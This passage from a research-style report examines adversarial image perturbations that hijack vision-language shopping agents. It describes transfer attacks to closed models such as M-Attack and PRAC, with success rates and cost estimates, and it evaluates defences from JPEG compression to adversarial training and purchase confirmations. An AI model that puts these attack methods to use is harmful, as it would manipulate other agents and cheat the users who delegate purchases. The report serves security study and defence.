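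The entries for VisualWebArena-Adv in the table refer to different attacks. In the test shop, Han and colleagues adapted Wu and colleagues' captioner attack, using BLIP-2 instead of LLaVA to write the captions. SeeAct and WebVoyager have no captioner, so for these agents Han and colleagues aimed the perturbation at the model's written reasoning. They trained this perturbation on a single screenshot, and its success fell to between 0% and 5.5% on new page layouts.

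Seip and Hein tested Wu and colleagues' black-box attack, which uses CLIP models, at half the original ε. They used it to make a T-shirt fit descriptions such as "well-designed" and "durable", rather than, for example, to give an item a false colour. They conclude that the effect on CLIP models doesn't carry over to the VLMs they attacked. But the effect may have carried over without a slightly more "durable" shirt winning more sales.

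Neither study's description of its baselines mentions first reproducing an earlier attack's result in its original setting. Without that step, a low score could mean that the attack is fragile, that it doesn't suit the new goal, or that the new implementation is worse than the original. In all three papers, the newest method also won by a wide margin on a test designed around the problem it was built to solve.

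### Disruption and control

An attack can change what a model says without making it say anything useful to the attacker. Liu and Lao (2026) measured these two effects separately in *VisInject*. They chose seven target phrases, including a web address and a request for a card number, and trained images to make several VLMs produce them. A second network turned each image into noise of at most 16/255, and they added this noise to ordinary photos and screenshots. Four open VLMs then answered harmless questions about the clean and altered pictures.

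A text-comparison program counted 66.4% of 6,615 answer pairs as changed. A language model acting as judge found any trace of the attacker's content in only 50 pairs (0.756%), and the target phrase in two. One of the four models, BLIP-2, never changed its answers, although it was a training target. Among the other three, more than 99% of answers changed and about 1.1% contained some of the attacker's content.

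The low rate of control is partly due to this method, because the second network tends to preserve the target's theme but not its exact words. On a scanned shipping bill, for example, an attack aimed at the phrase "card number" made one model output made-up account and bank details instead. Attacks computed directly on the model they target, such as WebMirage, achieve far more control. The 66.4% figure may also overstate the disruption, since it includes answers where only the wording changed. The judge rated 46.6% of answers as substantially changed, and a test with random noise of equal strength would show how many of those changes were due to the attack.

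*VisInject* shows why a changed answer is poor evidence of a hijack. *MissClick* (2026), a study of models that convert instructions into click positions, also distinguishes between the two. It counts an untargeted attack as successful if the click lands outside the correct region, and a targeted attack only if the click lands inside the region the attacker chose.

In shopping tests, disruption can look like control even when only clicks on the attacker's item are counted, because a confused agent still has to click something. An agent that picks at random from four items will choose the attacker's a quarter of the time, even if it never did so on the clean page. Mild confusion alone could therefore explain the rates of 8.9% to 18.4% that Han and colleagues measured for the two earlier attacks. A trial with random noise, like the one Qian and Kang ran, would help settle whether it does.

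### What a measured ε leaves out

A study can report a very small ε partly because it asks little else of the picture. Suppose *T* is the set of conditions under which the attack has to work, such as particular models, screen sizes and levels of compression. The smallest sufficient amplitude is then

$$\epsilon_T = \min\{\, \|\delta\|_\infty : \text{the attack succeeds under every condition in } T \,\}$$

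Adding a condition to *T* can only rule out perturbations, so ε_T stays the same or rises. An ε measured on one known model, with the exact pixels the search produced, is therefore a lower bound on the ε the same attack would need in use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to their TokRA results.

The bound applies only to the search method used. No method is guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation that works, so a failure at ε = 4/255, even under ideal conditions, doesn't prove that 4/255 is safe. A better method might produce a usable picture at the same ε.

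With the pixel budget unchanged at 16/255, JPEG compression lowered WebMirage's success from 91.9% to 75.2%, and on unrelated model families it succeeded in at most 23.8% of trials. Even the 91.9% doesn't account for a shop's upload system, which may resize and compress a real seller's picture, because Han and colleagues inserted the picture in their own browser.

### What a comparable study has to state

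Researchers should report ε and the area share with each success rate. Han and colleagues give no area share for their main result, where picture sizes varied between tasks, so readers can't tell where the 91.9% falls on the same paper's curve of success against size. Researchers should also report the dimensions of the picture and the screenshot, since Wu and colleagues' test suggests that the area share alone isn't enough. They should measure ε on the file the agent receives, as *MissClick* does for its illustrations by subtracting the processed clean image from the final saved one. Results at several strengths and sizes are much more useful than results at a single setting, because the more successful of two attacks can become the less successful one when ε doubles.

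A study should also state exactly what it counted as success, whether the model's output, an executed click or a lasting result. It should say whether the test pages had been used in the search for the perturbation and how many runs were excluded. It should report results for the same tasks with clean images and with random noise of equal strength. It should also list every step the image went through before reaching the model, such as uploading, compression and scaling, so that readers can judge how close the test came to real use.

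An average success rate should be reported with both its standard deviation and its standard error, which are easy to confuse. When Qwen3-VL gave only actions, Seip and Hein's attack succeeded in about 81% of trials, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points between products and a standard error of about 4 points. The standard deviation matters more to a seller with one shirt to sell, because some photos work much better than others. The standard error is the one needed to compare the average success rates of two attacks.

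A study that re-tests an earlier attack should list every change to the attack's target, ε, models and training, and should also run the attack once in its original setting. If the attack matches its published success rate there but fails on the new pages, the new conditions are probably responsible. If it fails in both places, the new implementation may be at fault.

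## Models the attacker cannot inspect

The highest success rates so far came from attackers who could compute gradients through the model they attacked. A seller can't do this when a shopper's agent runs on Claude or GPT-6 Astra, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't release those models' parameters. The seller can instead compute the perturbation on open models, known as *surrogates*, but it transfers only if the closed model responds to the same faint patterns. Researchers can now change how most closed models describe a picture, but they have had much less success changing what a closed model does with a page.

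### Open image encoders as surrogates

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, first examined why earlier transfer attacks failed. The failed perturbations looked much like uniform noise, with no recognisable shapes. Depending on the attack and the closed model, between 6% and 76% of the failures produced vague descriptions, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". In those cases the perturbation affected the model but conveyed nothing specific.

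Their own attack, M-Attack, needs a target picture that shows what the closed model should describe. At each of 300 steps, the software cuts a random piece out of the altered picture, covering at least half of it, and enlarges the piece to full size. It then adjusts the pixels so that the surrogates' vectors for this piece move closer to their vectors for a piece of the target picture. In simplified notation, the attacker solves

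$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\,c'}\Big[\cos\big(f_j(c(x+\delta)),\; f_j(c'(x_{\text{target}}))\big)\Big]$$

where *f*₁ to *f*ₘ are the surrogates and *c* and *c'* are random crops. M-Attack uses three CLIP encoders as surrogates. A pattern that moves all three in the same direction is more likely to move a fourth, unknown encoder too, and success fell by about 40% when Li and colleagues used only one. The cropping matters even more. Without it, the altered picture ended up closest to the target by the surrogates' own measure, yet it transferred worst, because the search had fitted the perturbation too closely to those particular encoders.

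*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* traces a remaining weakness to the way encoders divide images into patches. Changing a crop slightly moves pixels into different patches, so even heavily overlapping crops give gradients in almost unrelated directions. Its attack, M-Attack-V2, therefore averages the gradient over ten crops at each step. It also adds two more images that resemble the target and uses four CLIP encoders with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels.

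The choice of surrogates can determine whether an attack succeeds. With two CLIP encoders that use 14-pixel patches as surrogates, the attack succeeded in 94% of cases on GPT-4o and 6% on Claude 3.7. With two that use 32-pixel patches, the rates were 79% and 70%. Tests with only the first pair might have led researchers to conclude that Claude 3.7 resisted transfer attacks, so a failed transfer is weak evidence that a model is safe unless the researchers tried a varied set of surrogates.

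These attacks take little computing power. A version of M-Attack-V2 that uses two crops per step needs about 24 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card.

### Changing how closed models describe a picture

The M-Attack-V2 tests used 100 pairs of photographs and perturbed the whole picture. Another language model judged whether the closed model's description of the perturbed picture was similar enough to its description of the target.

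| Closed model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

In a separate comparison at 16/255, the attack succeeded on Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 97% of cases and on GPT-6 Luna in 76%. The table gives 58% for GPT-6 Luna, so small differences between models in these tests mean little. A larger test with 1,000 pairs gave somewhat lower success rates for the three GPT-6 models, between 52% and 61%. Adding two surrogates that aren't CLIP models raised the success rates for the GPT-6 models on the original 100 pairs to between 73% and 83%.

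An older transfer attack scored at most 5% on each of these models, so the judge rarely counted an unrelated description as a success. But the test accepts descriptions that match only part of the target. When the researchers instead required every keyword that people had assigned to the target picture, M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 20% of cases on GPT-6 Astra and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Newer models haven't become consistently harder to fool. The original M-Attack, also at 16/255, succeeded in 95% of cases on GPT-4o in 2025 and in 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but its success rate on Claude rose from 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two papers used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but a different judge is unlikely to explain such large changes in opposite directions.

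Reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model either. M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 98% of cases against OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture while reasoning. In one example, o3 described the middle of the picture as uncertain and inspected it more closely, but its final answer still resembled the target. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning happens only in text, after the vision component has processed the altered pixels.

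### Why a purchase is harder to change than a description

All of these tests measured descriptions of a single picture rather than an agent's actions. Li and colleagues' pictures were 224 × 224 pixels, almost exactly the size of the seller's photo on the example page. But the closed model received only that one picture, while a model on a shopping page also receives four other photos, along with names and prices that the seller's pixels can't alter. The success rate of Wu and colleagues' black-box attack on GPT-4o fell from 19% to 10% when the picture reached the model inside a screenshot instead of separately.

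The attack is also limited in what it can convey. An encoder's vector represents what a picture shows, so the attacker can push it towards the content of another picture, but no picture means "click element 3". The seller has to find a false appearance that leads to a sale. A photo of a dragon shirt is the obvious target if the user wants a shirt with a dragon on it, but the choice is much less clear if any white T-shirt will do. Seip and Hein's attempt to make products look "durable" through CLIP surrogates failed even on open models, so lack of access to a closed model isn't the only obstacle.

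Even with access to the encoder, it is harder to make a model produce a chosen description than a wrong one. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open VLMs using gradients through the vision encoder alone, pairing 1,000 photographs with randomly chosen targets. With ε at 0.05, or about 13 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, the description no longer matched the original picture in at least 93% of cases on every model. It matched the target in 41% of cases on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision.

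Quadrupling the budget raised the rate on Qwen2.5-VL to 25% but made almost no difference on Phi-3.5-Vision. A better search might help more than a larger budget, since TokRA replaced the subject in 33% of pairs on Qwen2.5-VL at 4/255.

The description results matter most for agents that zoom in on a product photo or have a closed model caption it, because the photo then fills most or all of the image the model receives, as it did in the M-Attack tests. A seller could then plausibly make a closed model misjudge a shirt's colour or print, though whether that wins the sale depends on what the user asked for.

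### Attempts to transfer a hijack

Han and colleagues used the WebMirage attack, with a pixel budget of 16/255, to test whether a perturbation computed on one model would make an agent running on another model click the attacker's item. The table gives some of the results.

| Perturbation computed on | Agent runs on | Relationship | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | CogAgent | close relatives | 93.5% |
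| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | close relatives | 92.5% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | close relatives | 88.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | close relatives | 81.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | different families | 23.8% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.6 | different families | 15% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | different families | 4.5% |

Closely related models largely share a vision encoder and the software that prepares images for it, so a perturbation affects them in much the same way. Across model families, the attack's success rate never exceeded 23.8%, and some of those clicks could have happened simply because the model was confused.

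Han and colleagues found that the perturbation still made models from other families more likely to write the attacker's command. For the transfer from Phi-3 Vision to LLaVA-1.6, their figures imply that the average probability of each token in the command rose from about 28% to 48%. For the transfer from MiniCPM-o to MiniCPM-V 2.5, it rose from about 29% to 89%. A partial shift may be enough to change a loosely judged description, but an agent's click requires the right element number. If another number remains even slightly more likely, the agent clicks that element instead of the attacker's target.

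All the models in that test were open. Seip and Hein tried their attention attack, PRAC, on two closed models. They computed each altered photo using Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL together, with three times the usual number of steps and ε still at 8/255. Both closed models chose products with clean photos in 21% to 24% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the altered product in about 25%, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it in 18% to 19%. The attack therefore had little or no useful effect on either model.

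Seip and Hein chose these two models because they are among the smallest their developers offer and probably closest in size to the surrogates. The result is therefore weak evidence about larger closed models. It may also depend on the kind of attack. PRAC changes how attention is distributed inside the language model, and Seip and Hein point out that the search cannot target that distribution in a model whose design is unknown. M-Attack relies only on what image encoders have in common. An attacker might be able to combine the two approaches, for example by searching for a perturbation that changes the encoder's output in a way many language models favour.

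*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) found a similar barrier in earlier work on jailbreaks. It covered more than 40 VLMs and looked for a single image that would make many of them produce text they were trained to refuse. Images that transferred broadly were very hard to make, even though text jailbreaks computed on open models had worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Transfer partly succeeded between VLMs that started from identical parameters and differed only in how much further training they had. It failed when the training procedure differed in the number of stages. The researchers took this as evidence that the connection between the vision encoder and the language model is critical. M-Attack's later success doesn't contradict this, because a wrong description requires much less of the language model than a jailbreak does.

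Qian and Kang's 35% to 41% on three closed models is still the strongest evidence that a faint perturbation can change a closed model's choice, though their two-product pages were an easier test than the seller faces. Given this result and Wu and colleagues' 10%, closed models can't be assumed to be safe, but the seller's attack is much less dependable than it would be with white-box access.

Attacks that people can see transfer far better. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes attack pages, including pop-ups, optimised against agents running on Qwen3-VL. Averaged over several defences, the most successful pages compromised those agents in 97% to 98% of runs and, when reused unchanged, compromised agents running on Gemma 4 and Muse-Glimmer in 84% to 95%. Like the nearly invisible text described earlier, a pop-up relies on meaning that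 any capable model can interpret. An attacker who wants to reach many unknown models therefore has a reason to use readable content, even though shoppers might notice it.

### Developers' tests and real-world use

This difference in transfer matters when judging a developer's security tests. A closed model that resists visible instructions may still misread an optimised picture, and the reverse is also possible. Readers can therefore apply a low success rate for "prompt injection" or "visual attacks" to the seller's photo only if the developer states that the tests included optimised perturbations. For instance, Anthropic runs classifiers on screenshots, but readers can't infer from this how often a faint perturbation would get past them or change the model's choice.

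The developer can also compute gradients through its own model, which outside researchers cannot do. A white-box test using those gradients would show how vulnerable the model is if an attacker found good surrogates or obtained the parameters. A transfer test from a varied set of open encoders would come closer to what a seller can do today. The figures for open and closed models suggest that the two results could differ widely.

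The hijacks described so far all took place in experiments without real customers. They show what an attacker could do, but they are not evidence that anyone has used the method to cheat real shoppers.

Real cases would also be hard to recognise. If an agent buys an acceptable T-shirt from one seller instead of another, the user has little reason to complain, and the sale looks ordinary in the shop's records. An investigator would need to notice that agents favour the listing more than human shoppers do, obtain the picture, and test it against a clean version. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that no one is trying. An attack that ran a harmful command on a user's computer would leave clearer traces.

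### Why agents built on open-weight models are more exposed

Seip and Hein note that companies fine-tune open models into their own agents, and that the licences of Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL allow commercial use. *MIRAGE* adds that users of open models avoid the per-token fees of closed ones. Even if a company keeps its fine-tuned version private, an attacker can download the original model and compute a perturbation on it.

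PRAC's success rate stayed within 2.6 percentage points of the original model's on three such versions: PEARL and SEA-LION, both derived from Qwen3-VL, and a fine-tuned GLM-4.6V. On NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2, also derived from Qwen3-VL, the rate fell from 94.4% to 57.8% when agents wrote out their reasoning, and from 80.8% to 35.0% when they gave only an action. Even 35.0% is well above the clean rate of about 20%. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken the attack considerably, but a company can't rely on it to do so, and the results don't identify which part of NVIDIA's training caused the drop.

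A larger model from the same family may also be vulnerable. Zini and colleagues point out that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL has the same vision encoder as the 3-billion-parameter version. The encoder makes up less than 1% of the larger model, so an attacker can target it alone with modest hardware. They argue that any system with the same encoder is exposed, but they tested each perturbation only on the model used to compute it. The two versions have different language models after the encoder, and the jailbreak study suggests that the language model matters too.

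The seller usually won't know which model a visitor's agent uses. Computing a photo on several models at once reduces this problem. Seip and Hein's combined photos had lower success rates than photos made for one model each, by about 5 to 7 percentage points on Qwen3-VL and 21 to 24 on Kimi-VL, but they still succeeded in roughly three-quarters of trials on Kimi-VL. They also succeeded in 75% to 89% of trials on SEA-LION, which was not used to compute them.

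The attack can increase a seller's sales even if most agents are immune. Suppose agents choose the seller's product 20% of the time when its photo is unaltered. If one agent in ten runs on a vulnerable model and chooses the product 75% of the time when the photo is altered, while the others still choose it 20% of the time, the seller's share of all agent purchases rises from 20% to 25.5%, a 27.5% increase in sales. The seller can also test the altered photo on downloaded models before uploading it and discard any version that doesn't work.

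## Defences and what they cost

Every defence against perturbed images has a drawback, usually lower accuracy on ordinary pages, more computing time or more demands on the user's attention. Test results also depend on whether the attacker could adapt to the defence. If researchers compute a perturbation on an unprotected model and then switch the defence on, they test the defence only against attackers who don't expect it. In an adaptive test, the attacker includes the defence in the search for a perturbation.

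### Compression, blur and noise

The simplest defences alter the picture before the model receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, blur averages neighbouring pixels, and random noise covers the perturbation's pattern. Han and colleagues tested all three against WebMirage at ε = 16/255, applying them to every product picture on the page. Seip and Hein ran similar tests on PRAC at ε = 8/255. The PRAC figures below are averages over four models with the prompt used in the search.

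| Processing | WebMirage: attack success | WebMirage: accuracy on clean pages | PRAC: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% | 87.2% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 75.2% | 89.3% | 22.6% |
| Blur | 82.5% | 100% | 25.2% |
| Moderate noise | 81.4% | 90.2% | 38.9% |
| Strong noise | 45.7% | 58.5% | 23.0% |

The two studies used different kinds of noise, but the typical size was similar: about 4 to 5 steps for moderate noise and 8 to 9 for strong noise. Clean accuracy starts at 100% because Han and colleagues kept only tasks the agent had completed without an attack.

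JPEG, blur and strong noise cancelled nearly all of the PRAC attack's effect, bringing the rate at which agents chose the altered product close to the roughly 21% for an unaltered one. WebMirage resisted these defences much better, probably in part because its ε was twice as large. Strong noise halved its success, but the same noise left agents failing more than 40% of tasks with no attacker present. Seip and Hein did not measure how the processing affected ordinary work, but they warn that it could harm tasks that require reading small text.

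The attackers who made the perturbations in the table did not expect the images to be processed. Seip and Hein repeated the JPEG test with an attacker who expected the compression. JPEG rounds numbers, which leaves the search without a useful gradient, so they replaced JPEG with a smooth approximation during the search and used real JPEG compression in the test. PRAC's average success rate rose from 22.6% to 41.3%, with individual models ranging from 32.4% (GLM-4.6V) to 53.3% (Qwen3-VL).

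This recovered about 29% of the loss on average and 44% on Qwen3-VL, which the paper describes as a large part. JPEG therefore still helped against an attacker who knew the exact quality setting, but agents again chose the seller's product about twice as often as without the attack.

### Why a defence may change pixels by more than ε

Seip and Hein point out that the processing that stopped PRAC changed some colour values by far more than the attacker's 8 steps. The largest change was about 101 steps for JPEG at quality 75 and about 167 for the stronger blur. This isn't a weakness in itself, because the agent's software can process a copy of the photo that no shopper sees. The seller has to respect ε because shoppers look at the photo, but the developer can change the agent's copy by any amount that leaves the agent accurate.

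The size of the change is also a poor guide to whether a defence will work. Darkening the picture by 15 steps, almost twice the attacker's limit, lowered PRAC's success on Qwen3-VL only from 93.3% to 89.3%. All the pixels darkened together, so the differences between them, which carry the perturbation, stayed almost the same.

Visible quality matters again if the shop processes the photos that sellers upload. Zhang, Li and colleagues, who introduced Chameleon, found that adding random noise to uploaded pictures worked against their attack but visibly degraded them. That would be a poor choice for a site that sells photography or art.

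### Moving the picture by a few pixels

A gentler defence shifts the image so that the vision encoder's fixed patches divide it in different places. In one example from *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026), LLaVA-1.5 answered a question about a perturbed picture wrongly. Shifting the picture by three pixels restored the correct answer, but shifting it by fourteen did not. LLaVA-1.5's patches are fourteen pixels wide, so the larger shift moved whole patches without changing their contents. On Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, shifts of one or two patch widths also gave much less protection than most other shifts.

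One defence lightly smooths the picture and then shifts, rotates or rescales it. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures, LLaVA-1.5 scored 48.6% with clean pictures and 10.9% under an attack at 4/255. With the defence, it scored 45.8% with clean pictures and 42.4% under attack. The defence needs no retraining or extra runs of the model, and it scored higher under attack than 13 alternatives on all four datasets in the comparison.

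Those attackers did not know about the defence, but Chen and colleagues report that it still helped when attackers averaged their gradients over random versions of the processing. They tested it on captioning, question answering and classification, but not on agents. A shift of three pixels may be less effective against a seller who has already trained a photo to work in several positions on the page, because those positions can line up differently with the patches.

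*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports a similar result for random noise. The noise raised LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of specially trained models, even when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies, and it lowered scores on clean pictures only a little. But Malik and colleagues say noise does not protect against attackers who have full access and adapt to the complete defence, and they recommend it only against attackers who don't know what processing the user applies.

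### Training on perturbed pictures

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the picture. At each step, the developer searches for a perturbation that makes the model fail, then adjusts the model's parameters θ so that it gives the right answer *y* anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) estimate that the inner search often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training.

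Robust CLIP, which Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, kept computation low by briefly retraining only the image encoder. The new encoder is trained to give a perturbed picture nearly the same vector that the original encoder gives the clean one, so developers can swap it into an existing VLM. Malik and colleagues argue that staying this close to the original encoder limits how robust the new one can become. Wang, Xie and colleagues instead trained an encoder on perturbed pictures from the start, which took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. They then also trained the whole VLM on perturbed pictures.

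One test of these models used attacks meant to make them output exact sentences, such as one with a link to a malicious site. It covered six sentences, with ten images for each. The attack always succeeded on a model with an ordinary encoder. At a pixel budget of 4/255, it never succeeded on either kind of robust model. At 16/255, it succeeded in 65% of attempts on a model with Robust CLIP and in 3.3% (2 of 60) on the most robust new model.

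Agents need to read text in images, such as prices, so a defence that impairs reading makes them less useful. Robust CLIP lowered accuracy on TextVQA from 37.0% to 26.2%. The most robust new model scored 38.9%, compared with 46.1% for an ordinary encoder at the same resolution, and it needed a larger encoder to reach that score. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that a robust version of CLIP also did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of the paper's tests with natural variations in pictures.

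Adversarial training can't simply be added at the end to a model with an ordinary encoder. When Malik and colleagues tried this with a LLaVA model, average accuracy on questions about clean pictures fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and the strongest attack at 8/255 still reduced accuracy to zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues had a similar failure. When Malik and colleagues started from a robust encoder, the model scored 49.4% on clean pictures and 30.2% under the same attack. This is a large improvement, but the attack still spoiled about two-fifths of the answers the model would have got right.

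These defences were trained with budgets of 4/255 to 8/255, which reaches the ε used in PRAC but not the 25/255 and roughly 32/255 used in the attacks that made agents run commands. The test at 16/255 is encouraging, especially since the attacker controlled the whole picture. However, forcing a model to produce an exact sentence is much harder than swaying its choice among five acceptable shirts, so a model that resists the first attack may not resist the second.

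The evidence from shopping agents is less favourable. Qian and Kang found that robust encoders only partly reduced the success of their attack at 8/255. Combining the encoders with a checking procedure, Verify-then-Act, reduced the attack's success rate to below 10%, but also lowered accuracy somewhat on clean screens. Seip and Hein want developers of open models such as Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V to show that their models withstand these attacks, for example through adversarial training.

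### What mathematical guarantees cover

A test can show only that a particular attack failed. A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the output. The best-known method, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many copies of a picture with different random noise and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the same answer appears with probability *p* above one half, the answer is safe from any perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

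$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For the seller's photo, this limit is far too small. Suppose σ is 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, or about 64 colour steps, which is already very heavy noise, and the agent still makes the same choice in 99.9% of copies. Then *R* is about 0.77. A perturbation that changes all 153,228 colour values of the photo by 8 steps has an ℓ2 size of about 12.3. Spread evenly over the photo, the certified change would be half a step per colour value, less than a screenshot can record.

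Smoothing was designed for classifiers. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend it to models that write text. They sort each response into a category, such as a particular command to a robot, and a developer could treat "click the third listing" as a category too. They also show that a hundredth to a thousandth of the usual number of noisy copies can be enough with little loss, but an agent would still need many model runs for a single click. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current guarantees work best for image encoders and largely don't cover attacks on a complete system's behaviour.

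Another kind of certificate covers any change confined to a limited area of the image. *PatchCleanser* (2021) covers parts of an image with masks and compares the classifier's answers. At least one mask will hide the whole patch, and if the answers differ, a second round of masks determines which one to use. On ImageNet, the method certified 66.4% of images against a square patch covering 1% of the pixels. For a 2% patch, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives a certified accuracy of 62.1%, with 83.9% accuracy on clean images.

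This guarantee holds at any ε, so it would cover even a brightly coloured patch. But the seller's photo fills almost 5% of the page, and masking works less well for shopping than for classification. A picture of a dog usually still shows a dog when 2% of the picture is hidden. But if an agent is choosing between shirts by their prints, hiding one photo removes information it needs, so the answers may disagree even when nobody has tampered with anything.

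### Warnings and checks inside the agent

Some defences try to make the agent more careful instead of altering the image. Wu and colleagues tested several against their captioner attack, which reached the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks on GPT-4o. Telling the model to trust the screenshot over conflicting text and to ignore suspicious instructions didn't help, nor did telling it to stop as soon as it noticed a conflict. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text first lowered the rate to 27.5%, a difference of seven tasks out of 200.

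A consistency check did far better, cutting attack success almost to zero. GPT-4o captioned each picture on the page separately, and its caption replaced the original text if the two disagreed. The check is expensive because each picture needs its own call to the model, and 70% of the test pages had more than ten pictures.

The check also gives the attacker another target because it relies on GPT-4o's captions. Wu and colleagues' black-box attack had already put the attacker's content into 38% of those captions, so they give 38% as the upper limit on an adaptive attacker's success, which is higher than the initial 31%. The true figure is probably lower, since agents that relied on GPT-4o's captions reached the attacker's goal in 19% of tasks.

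Han and colleagues tried a similar check against WebMirage, and the attack's success rate fell only from 91.9% to 90.5%. WebMirage changes which item the agent selects and doesn't need to produce a false caption. WebSentinel, which looks for injected instructions in a page's text, lowered the success rate to 86.5%, although the attack contains no such instructions.

A model with an instruction hierarchy is meant to rank the developer's and user's instructions above anything it reads on a page. Wu and colleagues suspect that training on such a hierarchy explains why their captioner attack succeeded less often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4V. Seip and Hein added the ranking to the agent's prompt, a weaker measure than training, and also tried asking the agent to reconsider its choice.

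| Model | PRAC, no defence | With instruction hierarchy | With request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 93.3% | 91.9% | 66.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.5% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Kimi-VL | 97.7% | 97.5% | 93.5% |
| EvoCUA | 75.4% | 67.9% | 62.3% |

The hierarchy had little to enforce because PRAC gives the model no instruction to disobey. Asking the agent to reconsider helped noticeably on two models, but the agent still saw the altered photo when it reconsidered. The wording of the request also matters. Seip and Hein avoided asking "are you sure?" because a model may take that as a hint that it was wrong and switch products whether or not there was an attack.

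A separate checker can help if the perturbation doesn't affect it. Zhang, Li and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V3 compare each proposed action with the user's request and stop any that looked inconsistent or risky. This gave moderate protection against Chameleon but made the agent slower and less useful. Chameleon tries to make the agent open a web address the user didn't request, which is much easier to spot than buying a different T-shirt.

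### Random labels for page elements

WebMirage targets the label of the seller's item, so Han and colleagues also tried replacing simple labels such as "A" with random six-character codes that changed at every step. Over 630 retail tasks, attack success fell from 93.8% to 11.7%.

Clean accuracy fell from 100% to 15.9%. Agents using MiniCPM-o completed 5.3% of clean tasks and clicked the attacker's item in 5.5% of attacked ones. It is hard to tell how much of the protection came from hiding the label and how much from agents that could no longer click anything reliably. Han and colleagues suggest training models to use random labels, but it is unknown whether the protection would survive that training. Random labels might not affect an attack such as PRAC, which doesn't aim for a label.

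### Limits on what the agent may do

A developer can also accept that the model will sometimes be fooled and limit what the agent can do. This works well against the most damaging attacks. If a shopping agent has no access to a terminal, a perturbed image can't make it run a command, whatever the model writes. If the agent does need a terminal, its software can ask the user before running anything, and a user who only wanted to buy a T-shirt would have good reason to refuse an unexpected command.

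These controls have much less to detect when an attack leads to an ordinary purchase, since clicking on a product is what a shopping agent is supposed to do. WebGuard, which rates the risk of each action before the agent carries it out, did not change WebMirage's 91.9% success rate. A list of approved websites doesn't help either, since the seller's photo is on a legitimate shop.

Asking the user to confirm each purchase is more useful, but it catches only mistakes the user can recognise. A confirmation that shows a white T-shirt at a fair price looks right to someone who asked for a white T-shirt. The confirmation's details also have to come from the shop's checkout page, because a hijacked model might misstate the item or its price.

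Fixed rules can protect the parts of a request that software can check without the model. For example, Qian and Kang's attack often made agents ignore a firm $50 limit, but a program that read the total at checkout and refused anything over the limit would block such purchases with almost no overhead. Software could also find the cheapest of five shirts by sorting their prices, without using the photos.

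No such rule can decide which of five similarly priced shirts has the nicest print. The agent could show the user all five and let them choose. This would defeat the seller's attack, but the user would have to do the work they wanted to delegate.
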